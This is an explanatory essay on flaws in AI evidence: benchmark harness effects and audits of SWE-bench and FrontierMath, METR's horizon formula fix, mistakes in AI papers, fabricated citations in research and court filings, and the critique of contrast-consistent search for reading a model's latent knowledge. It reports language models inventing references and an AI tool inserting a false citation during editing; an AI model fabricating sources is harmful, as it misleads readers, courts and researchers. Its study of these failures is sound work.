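The harness also affects scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared four popular benchmark libraries and found that they used different prompts and allowed different amounts of randomness in the answers. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that one model scored between 74% and 80% on the same science questions, depending on the configuration. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the software that gives the model its tools moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

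These settings aren't mistakes in themselves. The mistake is to compare two scores from different setups and credit the difference to the models.

In research on *reinforcement learning*, in which a training program rewards a model for right answers, it is easy to mistake better formatting for better reasoning. The claimed benefit is the score after training minus the score before, so anything that lowers the score before training inflates the benefit. Suppose a model solves 60 problems out of 100 but writes 20 of its correct answers in a format that the evaluation harness can't read, so it scores 40. After training, it solves 62 and formats them all properly. The paper would report a 22-point gain in reasoning, although 20 of those points came from formatting.

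In 2025 Nikhil Chandak, Shashwat Goel and Ameya Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning. In several of them, the score before training was well below the one the model's developers had published. The same year, Andreas Hochlehnert and colleagues reran a range of methods under uniform conditions and found that most of the reinforcement-learning methods gave modest gains, far smaller than originally claimed. Small tests made the problem worse, since the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition that many of these papers used, has 30 problems and one lucky answer adds 3.3 points. Many of the published gains need measuring again, though neither study implies that reinforcement learning never improves reasoning.

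### The benchmark corrections of 2026

OpenAI's report on SWE-bench Verified also covered the hidden tests. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description had left out, and 5.1% had other flaws.

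The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model often failed them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model working only from the descriptions would therefore struggle to score much above 84%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months, so much of the apparent slowdown may have come from the test itself.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but later in the year it audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer study. AI agents and a researcher reviewed them and judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while software engineers, in a separate review, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

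Models can pass some of the SWE-bench Pro tasks that the engineers judged broken. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587, but the engineers counted only 482 as sound, so the models must have passed at least 105 broken ones. The engineers faulted 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, mainly for tests so weak that an incomplete repair can pass. Even if the models passed all of those, they also passed at least 36 that the engineers faulted mainly for other reasons. A SWE-bench Pro score can therefore be too high as well as too low, and correcting it takes more than adding back the tasks that models unfairly failed.

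FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI developed with funding from OpenAI, had an even higher error rate. Expert mathematicians reviewed each problem before release. From a second review of a random sample, Epoch AI estimated that about one problem in 20 needed correction. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a corrected version on 12 June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, which together make up 42% of the original 350.

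The first estimate was too low by a factor of about eight. Many of the problems take a specialist hours or days to solve, so a reviewer may have judged whether a solution looked right without reworking it. Models that can solve such problems provide a second answer to compare with the official one. OpenAI also says that benchmark flaws are easier to find now that models can help look for them.

According to an Epoch post carried in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, scores rose on the corrected set while the rankings stayed broadly similar. The opposite happened to Models A and B. If the official answer to a hard problem is wrong, good models will all lose the point, because they are unlikely to give that same wrong answer by accident. The corrections changed the conclusion about how much mathematics the models could do.

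The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the hardest tier rose from about 35% to 72.5%, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied. Epoch normally excludes the tier's two public problems from its scores, so these percentages correspond to roughly 17 of 48 problems before the correction and 30 of 41 after it. Epoch corrected 12 problems in the tier, which could account for nearly all of the rise if GPT-5.5 gained a point on almost every one.

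News reports can mix scores from the two versions without anyone noticing. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* compares Claude Fable 5's 88% on the corrected tier with an earlier Anthropic model's score of below 10% in early 2026, before the corrected version existed. Unless the lower score comes from a later rerun, part of the difference is due to the corrections. Most of the difference must still be real progress, because the errors affected only 19 of the 50 problems.

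The fourth correction concerned a formula. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates each model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task that the model should complete half the time. It measures length by how long a skilled person needs. The chance of success on a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) explained in March that its program had mistakenly penalised large values of β, which made all the curves too shallow. A strong model succeeds at most of the available tasks, so its curve reaches 50% near the edge of the data or beyond, and a shallower curve gets there later. The repair, which the log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* dates to 3 March, lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

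If horizons double every four months, a 20% cut equals a little over a month of progress, so the conclusion that horizons have grown quickly still holds. The estimates were already very uncertain. In January, METR (2026) gave an upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 that was 2.3 times the estimate, and it had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks.

Other choices affect the estimates more than the mistake did. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, for instance, cuts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to just over 7. METR found that reasonable alternatives generally gave results within the published margins of error. But most of them lowered the horizons of recent models, so the published figures for those models are more likely to be too high than too low.

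### Mistakes in published AI papers

People also build on the papers that report these scores, and may copy a wrong formula from a paper into their code. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used GPT-5 to search 2,500 published papers for objective mistakes, such as invalid steps in a proof or a table that contradicts the text. The papers were a random sample from two leading AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and the journal TMLR. The researchers used one run of GPT-5 to list possible mistakes and a second to filter out false alarms.

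The checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in all but 19 papers. In NeurIPS papers the average rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, and in ICLR papers from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025. Longer appendices could explain some of the increase, but the NeurIPS average also rose when the checker was run on only the first ten pages. Authors may be fitting more mathematics into those pages, so the trend doesn't necessarily mean they have become more careless.

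To test the checker, the researchers examined 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263 (83.2%). They also planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60%. These rates suggest about 6.5 real mistakes per paper (4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60). This estimate is rough because planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and the 316 came from papers in which the checker had already reported something potentially serious.

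Most of the mistakes were minor and did not affect the main conclusions, but the checker reported at least one potentially substantive mistake in 24% of the ICLR papers, 31% of the NeurIPS papers and 36% of the TMLR papers. In a 2020 ICLR paper on controlling a system over time, one incorrect step invalidated three of the four main theoretical results.

The abstract of *To Err Is Human* overstates the share of mistakes that the checker fixed correctly. It gives the share as 75.8% of the mistakes identified, but that figure is 157 of the 207 fixes proposed. The checker proposed no fix for another 33 confirmed mistakes, so it correctly fixed 157 of 240, or 65%.

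Checking of this kind costs less than 50 cents a paper and could catch many mistakes before publication. But if everyone uses the same checker, the mistakes it misses will go uncaught everywhere. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors and the worst 30, but together they found 93, so it helps to use more than one. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information that a reader would need. He did not measure false alarms, which would also add up as more systems were used.

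### The case for shared tools

Shared tools have an advantage over private ones because many people can inspect the same code and one repair can reach all of them. Hugging Face responded to the gradient-accumulation report within a day. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, describes in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* how it tested models on that benchmark, found problems in Harbor, a shared framework for running such tests, and contributed the repairs. Nobody outside Chang's laboratory could have done that for his program. METR and Epoch could also issue corrected figures for many models at once, whereas critics of a flawed paper have to persuade each later author separately.

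This is a good argument for sharing tools, but having many users doesn't guarantee that anyone is checking, because each user can reasonably assume that somebody else has looked. Three experts had reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release in August 2024, yet OpenAI didn't publish the audit that found so many faulty tests until 18 months later.

People also tend to scrutinize a tool when it makes their results look bad. OpenAI picked its 138 problems because a model kept failing them, so they would seldom have included problems whose tests wrongly accepted bad solutions. Even in the broader audit of SWE-bench Pro, the reviewers working with AI agents named weak tests as the main fault in only 4.1% of the tasks, less than half the share that the engineers found.

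## References that do not exist or do not say what is claimed

Anyone can search for the title of a cited paper in a minute, but authors, reviewers and editors often don't. As a result, references made up by language models have appeared in thousands of papers and court filings, and judges have cited invented cases in their orders.

### How a model makes up a reference

A *fabricated reference* cites a work that does not exist. Language models produce these references because they write them as they write any other text, one token at a time, favouring tokens that are likely to come next. A model without a search tool cannot look up the reference. If thousands of documents cite a paper, the model has probably seen the full reference often enough to reproduce it. For an obscure paper, it may have learned only the topic, the names of researchers who work on it and the journals where they publish,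 and it fills the gaps with likely words.

Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, analyze a reference that a model produced in an experiment, to an article that doesn't exist. The model credited Schleider, Abel and Weisz with a 2022 article on single-session treatments for mental health in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. The first author does study such treatments, and the other two have published with her. The volume number fits the year, and the DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) begins like the journal's real ones. Knowing the field is little protection against such a reference, because every part is what a specialist would expect.

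Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four fields and searched three databases for them. The databases contained a match for 16.5% of the titles that only one model gave, and for 95.6% of those that at least three models gave. Every model also did worse when asked for recent work instead of foundational work. Both results fit the idea that models reproduce references that appeared often in their training data and make up the rest.

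Naser's headline hallucination rates, from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, overstate how often the cited work doesn't exist. He scored each reference from 0 to 100 by how well it matched a real one, and counted anything below 80 as hallucinated. But 58% of the references he counted as hallucinated scored between 65 and 79. He had another model search the web for 75 references in that band, and it classified 71 as genuine. Counting the whole band as real lowers the overall rate from 42% to 17% and the range across models to 9.3–23.8%, and Kimi K2.5 replaces Haiku 4.5 as the model with the highest rate. Naser chose models that could answer without searching, and several were small versions, so even the lower rates are weak evidence about a research tool built on the best current models.

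A model can also get a reference to a real work wrong. Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 a lawyer defending Anthropic in a copyright suit used the company's own model, Claude, to cite a real journal article, and the resulting reference had the wrong title and authors. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, gives an example with the right title and conference but the wrong authors and an impossible page number. Some audits count such references as fabricated and others don't, which is one reason their numbers disagree.

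### When the source is real but the claim isn't in it

A *misattributed reference* cites a real work that doesn't say what the author claims. It is much harder to catch than a reference to a work that doesn't exist, because a search for the title finds a real work. The studies of medical citations show that human authors misattributed claims long before language models existed.

Giving a model access to real sources solves only part of the problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinated 17–33% of the time. The study counted both false answers and answers that their sources didn't support, so the range doesn't measure how often the tools invented cases.

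A sentence supported by a fabricated reference may still be true. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who led a large audit of medical papers, told CBS News that false references often arise when an author states a fact and asks an AI tool for a citation. In that situation the author already believed the claim and would probably go on believing it without a reference. The harm falls on readers, who see evidence where there is none. This resembles the amplification that Greenberg found in muscle research, except that readers who follow the citation find no paper.

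An AI tool that Topaz was using to polish a paper inserted a false reference, which got through several layers of review before an editor noticed it, according to CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*.

### The phantom paper of 2000

Elsevier made up a reference to show authors its preferred format. It cited "The art of writing a scientific article", supposedly published in 2000 by Van der Geer and two others, but neither the paper nor the journal it was attributed to existed. The statistician Pieter Kroonenberg discovered this some years before ChatGPT, when he saw the reference in an Elsevier journal's instructions to authors and tried to look it up. Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017), in *The mystery of the phantom reference*, found 398 records in Web of Science that cited it.

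Nearly 90% of the papers that cited the Van der Geer reference were conference papers, and almost two thirds of those had appeared in Procedia, an Elsevier series. Harzing found a conference template that ended with this reference as a sample. She concluded that authors had written their papers inside the template and forgotten to delete it. Fewer than 0.5% of Procedia papers contained the mistake, but the series had about 85,000 papers, so the mistake produced hundreds of citations.

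About forty of the citing papers were in established journals, and some cited the phantom in their text rather than just leaving it in the reference list, where it would do little harm. Harzing could read 12 of the 20 most-cited papers that cited it, and eight of these used it to support a statement on an unrelated subject. She suspected that numbered references were partly to blame, since a reader who sees only a number has no reason to be suspicious. She also suspected that a software fault may have contributed. Several citing authors contacted for Retraction Watch's *The “phantom reference”* said the citation was a mistake, and one said that he had probably confused two similar references.

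Authors, editors and databases let the phantom paper through hundreds of times without any help from AI. It spread mostly from a shared template, so the errors were correlated but didn't come from a long chain of authors copying one another. A commenter on the Retraction Watch article described a case that does sound like such a chain. An influential thesis in music research cited an unpublished 1999 conference poster as if it were a paper, and others then cited the poster hundreds of times. They misspelled one author's name in several ways and gave one of the main results as anything from 50 to 450 milliseconds. The work was real, and a journal published it in 2008.

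### An audit of 111 million references

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for fabricated references in 2.5 million papers from four archives. Three hold preprints: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds articles from biomedical journals.

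The team's software extracted the title from each reference and looked for it in two large indexes of scholarly work, which contained 95.1% of the titles. A language model then removed items that weren't academic works and helped correct titles that the software had misread. The team searched Google Scholar for the 1.54% that were still unmatched.

An unmatched title may still belong to an obscure book or a paper in a journal that no database covers. The share of unmatched references was fairly steady until late 2022, so the team treated that share as the rate of ordinary matching failures and counted only the excess as fabricated. If 1,000 of every 100,000 references had no match before language models and 1,390 had none in 2025, the team would estimate that 390 were fabricated, but it couldn't identify which ones.

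| Archive | References checked | Estimated share fabricated, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 19.2 million (from a 10% sample of papers) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The last number is far too large to come from the sample alone, so it must be an estimate for the whole archive. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 fabricated references in the four archives in 2025, assuming that the trends continued to the end of the year. The steepest rise began in mid-2024.

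The estimate could be too high if researchers began citing more sources that databases don't cover, such as web pages or very new preprints, since the method would count these as fabricated. That probably isn't the main explanation, because papers whose wording suggested heavy AI use also had more unmatched references. The same was true of arXiv subfields, with a correlation of 0.44.

The estimate may also be too low. A real title with invented authors passes the check, and so does a title that Google Scholar shows several papers citing, even if nobody can find the work itself. The count can therefore miss the fabricated references that have misled the most people, because enough authors have copied them.

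Most of the affected papers contained only a few such references among many genuine ones. On arXiv, the share of papers with half or more of their references unmatched rose by only 0.1 percentage points, while the share with up to a tenth unmatched rose by 3.6 points. The authors tended to work alone or in small teams and to have published less than others in their field before 2023. When the researchers could link the names in a false reference to real scientists, those scientists had 69% more publications than the ones named in comparable genuine references.

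In medical papers, fabricated references are still much rarer than misattributed ones. Baethge and Jergas found that about 17% of references don't properly support the claim they are cited for. If 0.27% are fabricated, there are about sixty misattributed references for every fabricated one.

### What moderators and journals let through

Zhao and colleagues also had data on 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. They estimate that 78.8% of the fabricated references in submissions got past moderation. Although the moderators don't set out to check reference lists, they did better than chance at screening out fabricated references, which were about 4.5 times as frequent among the references in rejected manuscripts as in accepted ones. If that ratio and the 78.8% cover the same period, the rejected manuscripts contained only about 6% of all references but 21% of the fabricated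 ones.

Journals removed even fewer fabricated references from the papers they published. The team checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. The comparison excludes preprints that no journal accepted, so it doesn't show how many fabricated references journals stopped by rejecting papers.

After publication, false references can make later checks less reliable. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries that they couldn't link to any real publication, with a steep rise since 2024. Someone who searches for a fabricated title may find an entry and take it as confirmation that the work exists. The team adds that future language models may learn false references from papers that contain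 them, though its data can't show whether this has happened.

### Why the count in *The Lancet* is much lower

Topaz and his colleagues published their audit in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They also used PubMed Central, but found only 4,046 fabricated references in more than three years of papers, about half the number Zhao and colleagues estimate for August 2025 alone.

The main reason is probably which references the team checked. Of the 125.6 million references in the archive's data, the team checked the 97.1 million that carried a PubMed identifier and left out the other 23%, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). PubMed assigns these identifiers to the articles it lists, so a fabricated reference could be included only if someone had invented a number for it or software had attached another article's number. Most fabricated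 references are therefore probably among those the team left out.

Among the references it checked, the team called a reference fabricated only if the reference passed filters for mismatched data and appeared in none of four databases. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the team estimated how many of its positive findings were correct, but not how many fabricated references it missed.

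Topaz's team found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. Zhao's rate of 0.27% of references equals almost 1,400 per 10,000 papers, or 27 times as many, at about 51 references per paper.

A hand check by *Nature* suggests that the lower figure is a large underestimate. Naddaf and Quill worked with a company that used its software to rank more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious their references looked. Reporters then checked the 100 most suspicious and found that 65 cited at least one work that didn't seem to exist. That is 1.6% of the sample, even if none of the other publications had false references. Topaz's audit found such references in only one in 458 papers (0.2%) in 2025. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the *Nature* sample covered all subjects, and some of the false references in the 65 publications may be human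 mistakes.

The audits differ less on timing. The rate Topaz measured was flat in 2023, began to climb in mid-2024 and had risen more than twelvefold by early 2026. His team couldn't determine why, but mentioned paper mills (businesses that sell authorship of fake papers) and careless use of AI as possible causes. In one urology paper, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated, and all 18 were close to the paper's narrow subject, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. Review articles had a 57% higher rate than other papers, and Topaz said that some false references had already reached systematic reviews. At the time of the audit, publishers had done nothing about 98.4% of the affected papers.

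### Fabricated references at AI conferences

Even AI researchers, who should know the risk better than most people, publish papers with fabricated references. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, checked papers accepted by three leading AI conferences and USENIX Security, a computer security conference. They counted references to works that don't exist and references with substantially wrong author lists, but ignored errors in the year or venue. About one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security in 2025 contained at least two likely cases. Some were in award-winning papers.

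In most years and venues, fewer than 1% of references were false, but that can still affect a noticeable number of papers. If a paper has 50 references and each independently has a 0.7% chance of being false, the chance that two or more are false is about 5%. In reality, false references probably cluster in papers whose authors didn't check them.

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports nearly 300 papers with references to work that does not exist at language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half came from the most recent conference in the sample.

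Faulty software can also produce many false accusations. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) withdrew its first version's claim that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. İlter's program had garbled valid identifiers and extracted no citations from 16 of the papers. None of the 939 citations it had labelled as phantoms was fabricated. İlter then worked from the papers' source files, checked the doubtful references by hand, and found 13 fabricated ones among 9,012, or 0.14%. Nine of these combined a real work's subject with invented authors and an altered title or venue. Eleven of the 13 were in two papers, so the rate could easily be quite different in another set of surveys.

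### Invented cases in court

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, which a judge may be bound to follow. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York over an injury on a flight, and on 1 March 2023 his lawyers filed a brief citing several decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court they couldn't find those decisions. The judge ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies, and they submitted texts that ChatGPT had also made up. In June the judge fined them $5,000.

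The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court cases involving material invented by AI. He generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. Most entries involve invented court decisions, but the database also covers false quotations and other invented arguments. It had reached 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill.

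Large firms with many people to check their work have made the same mistake. In April 2026 the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a federal judge for about three dozen errors. According to Blaze News, these included false passages attributed to real cases, and the firm blamed some on clerical slips.

Someone can also cite an invented case without meaning to use a chatbot. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior British prosecutor who cited a non-existent case to the High Court. The case reportedly came from an AI answer generated during an internet search.

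Mata's opponents took two weeks to notice the invented decisions, whereas publishers have taken no action on most of the medical papers in Topaz's audit. A lawyer has to read the other side's cases to answer them, and gains a great deal by showing that one doesn't exist. Lawyers can also search databases of decisions, and a judge can order the other side to produce a copy. A scientific reviewer is usually an unpaid volunteer who gains nothing by searching for 50 titles. But nobody knows what share of invented cases the courts catch. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that many probably go unnoticed, that judges don't mention all the ones they notice, and that most state trial court decisions never reach the databases where Charlotin could find them.

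Courts may also be better at catching invented cases than misused ones. Blaze News reports that Charlotin's database contains roughly 1,500 instances of invented case law and 750 of misrepresented case law. In medical papers, the estimates above put misattributed references far ahead of fabricated ones. Chatbots may invent cases more often than they misrepresent them, but it is also much easier to prove that a case doesn't exist than that a lawyer has misread it.

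The check can fail when a judge relies on a draft from one side. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, a trial judge issued an order apparently drafted by the husband's lawyer. It cited two non-existent decisions, at least one of which helped to decide the dispute. The wife pointed this out on appeal, and in June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals cancelled the order and fined the lawyer $2,500. The following month a federal judge in New Jersey, Julien Neals, withdrew one of his own opinions after lawyers for the losing side showed that it contained false quotations. He later said that an intern had used ChatGPT.

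### Penalties, and whether they work

Court penalties range from a warning to a fine or worse. In May 2026 a federal judge in Louisiana found seven quotations in a lawyer's brief that were missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented them. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a clerk had caught false quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them, then filed the result without reading it. The judge ordered him to pay $1,000 and take a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion.

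Such penalties do not seem to have solved the problem. The software developer Simon Willison hoped in 2023 that publicity about the Mata case would teach lawyers to be careful, but he called that hope naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025). Charlotin's total grew from about 1,600 in mid-2026 to 2,184 in October. Lee counted 76 confirmed or suspected cases in Britain by 3 September (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026) and 100 by 28 October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

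The number of AI mistakes found in legal filings could be rising even if penalties work, because more people now use AI to write legal documents and more judges look for its mistakes. Measuring deterrence would require knowing what share of AI-assisted filings contain invented cases and whether that share falls after a penalty. In Britain most of the mistakes come from people representing themselves, who have no professional licence to lose.

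The Decoder reported in 2026 that arXiv has threatened authors with a one-year ban if they submit unchecked output from a language model, including invented sources. Zhao's measurements end in August 2025, so they can't show whether the ban has any effect. NeurIPS and ICLR both treat invented citations as grounds for rejecting or retracting a paper, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*.

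Rejecting papers keeps false references out even if it doesn't make authors more careful. Before ICLR 2026, a company automatically screened more than 700,000 citations in the submissions and flagged 9,000 for people to check. Around 1,000 manuscripts contained a flagged citation. The organisers rejected the manuscripts in which they confirmed an invented citation, but wouldn't say how many there were. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that in January 2026 she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions because of false references.

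The company that worked with *Nature* says its software flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published papers. The company sells this software to publishers, and journals may reject many of those submissions for other reasons. But the claim is compatible with Zhao's finding that 85.3% of fabricated references survive from preprint to journal, if journals mostly reject whole papers and seldom correct the reference lists in the papers they accept. Johnston doesn't let authors resubmit a paper she has rejected for problem citations, but they can still send it to another journal.

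## How the alignment literature corrects its mistakes

A journal can refuse a paper with false references, but much alignment research never goes to a journal. Researchers often build on a forum post or a preprint before anyone outside the team has checked it. Some academics consider the field sloppy partly for this reason. Its defenders reply that an open forum can expose a mistake in days, while a journal may take years.

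### Where alignment research appears

Most technical papers go to arXiv, where authors can post a corrected version or withdraw the paper. arXiv keeps the earlier versions. It has no comment section and no editor who attaches critiques to papers.

Much of the more conceptual work appears on LessWrong, a discussion site, and on its specialised companion, the Alignment Forum. Readers comment and vote, and authors can edit their posts at any time. Once a year, LessWrong users also review and vote on posts from an earlier year, by which time it is easier to judge which ideas have held up. The forum's founders thought an online forum would provide faster and more comprehensive peer review than a conference or journal.

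AI companies publish on their own blogs and in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. OpenAI's *Hello World*, which introduces its alignment blog, says the company will use the blog to get early feedback on sketches and notes it would not otherwise have published. Each company decides for itself whether to correct its posts.

Machine-learning conferences send papers to reviewers, and some publish the reviews. The organisers of the Alignment Journal, a new venue described below, call conference reviewers rushed and weakly motivated, and say that forums rarely provide deep expert review except for the most popular work. Their journal will compete with both, so they have a reason to stress these faults, but their point about forums matters a lot for interpreting the cases below.

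Most of these channels lack some things that a good journal provides. Only the author of a preprint or post can mark it as withdrawn, and an author who disagrees with the critics, or has lost interest, needn't respond. Two people who cite the same forum post may have read different versions. LessWrong shows which other posts link to a given post, so readers have some chance of finding a critique, but nothing connects a forum critique to the preprint it concerns. Reference software that warns about retractions can't warn about an objection in a comment thread.

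### A method for reading what a model knows

A language model can write something false even when its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) contain the right answer. In December 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed *contrast-consistent search*, or CCS, which tries to find the answer in the activations without a human telling it which answers are correct. In *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, Burns explained the larger hope that such a method, because it doesn't need human labels, might recover beliefs of a model that knows more than people do.

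CCS turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A *probe*, which is a small classifier, reads the activations for each text and outputs a probability that the text is true. If these are p⁺ and p⁻, training tries to make the following loss as small as possible:

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + (min{p⁺, p⁻})²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Burns and his colleagues argued that truth meets these conditions and that few other features inside a model are likely to.

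Criticism began while the paper was a recent preprint. *My reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge*, a blog post, objected that the headline accuracy gain of 4% was too small. Emmons (2023), in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, pointed out that nearly all the performance came from pairing the texts. Given the pairs, a standard technique that looks for the direction in which they differ most was about 97–98% as effective as the paper's method, Contrast Consistent Search (CCS). Another post, *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, showed that CCS could fail when the training questions had unequal numbers of true and false answers.

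Meanwhile, others were trying to improve the method. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky, 2023) extended it and replicated two earlier analyses. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) proposed a different loss.

A year after the original paper, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the loss can't single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, a probe can output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with the property, and the reverse for all others. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is 0, the best possible score, even though the probe's outputs don't depend on which answer is correct.

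This proves only that such probes are possible. Training might still happen to find the truth, so the team tested it by randomly adding "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of prompts about film reviews. Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, and in many runs CCS identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic test, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and CCS predicted what Alice thought of the film.

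The Alice prompt was rather contrived, since it said she was an expert and everybody copied her. With a model trained to follow instructions, the team had to repeat her opinion several times to get an equally clear result. But CCS was meant to detect a model's own knowledge, and a method that can confuse that knowledge with the opinion of a character in the text isn't safe to rely on.

Farquhar and colleagues also published a forum post saying they were more than 95% sure that CCS was unlikely to be directly helpful for alignment, and about 70% sure that the same was true of similar methods based on consistency. In the comments on *Discussion: Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge*, one reader worked out how CCS could have learned to detect the added word, then decided that the explanation was wrong and said so in an edit. The original comment was left in place, so readers can see the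 correction, which journals rarely allow.

### What later papers made of the critique

In their critique, Farquhar and colleagues also fixed a small flaw in the loss, which could penalize equal errors differently. If the right outputs are 1 and 0, a probe that outputs 0.8 and 0 gets a loss of 0.04, while one that outputs 1 and 0.2 gets 0.08. Their symmetric version gives both probes 0.04.

Two papers from November 2025, almost two years after the critique, differ in what they took from it. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, used the repaired loss and credited the critique for it. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) presented the original loss and described CCS as a way to extract "latent factual beliefs". The flaw in the loss is minor and may well not affect the paper's result, but the description is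 a bigger problem because it repeats the claim that the critique had refuted.

Schouten and Bloem accepted that CCS can find features other than truth, so their version of the method lists several candidate directions in the activations and measures how consistent each one is. They tested it on questions about cause and effect, where CCS did little better than guessing. The strongest direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, such as gracious guests or hungry ones. The second direction picked the right answer 70% of the time. Nobody had planted a distracting word in these questions, so this is good evidence that CCS can pick up other features in ordinary data too.

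Other papers fall in between. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compared its own method with CCS on a test of common misconceptions, and reported 91% accuracy against 63%, even when CCS used its best layer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field, introduces CCS in a paragraph that warns that it needs data with clear positive and negative cases, but not that it may find something other than truth. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that probes that scored at least 90% on general factual questions often did worse than chance on such questions after a long conversation.

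In this handful of papers, specialists in CCS knew about the critique and did better work as a result, while some people who only borrowed the method repeated the original description. The psychologists who cited ego depletion divided in much the same way. These papers are too few to show how often researchers ignored the critique.

Researchers are still looking for ways to get truthful answers from models without reliable human labels. In 2026 a post on Anthropic's alignment blog argued that most such methods are likely to face several common difficulties, and tested ways around them. Farquhar and colleagues had predicted that later methods would have trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

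### When researchers criticise their own work

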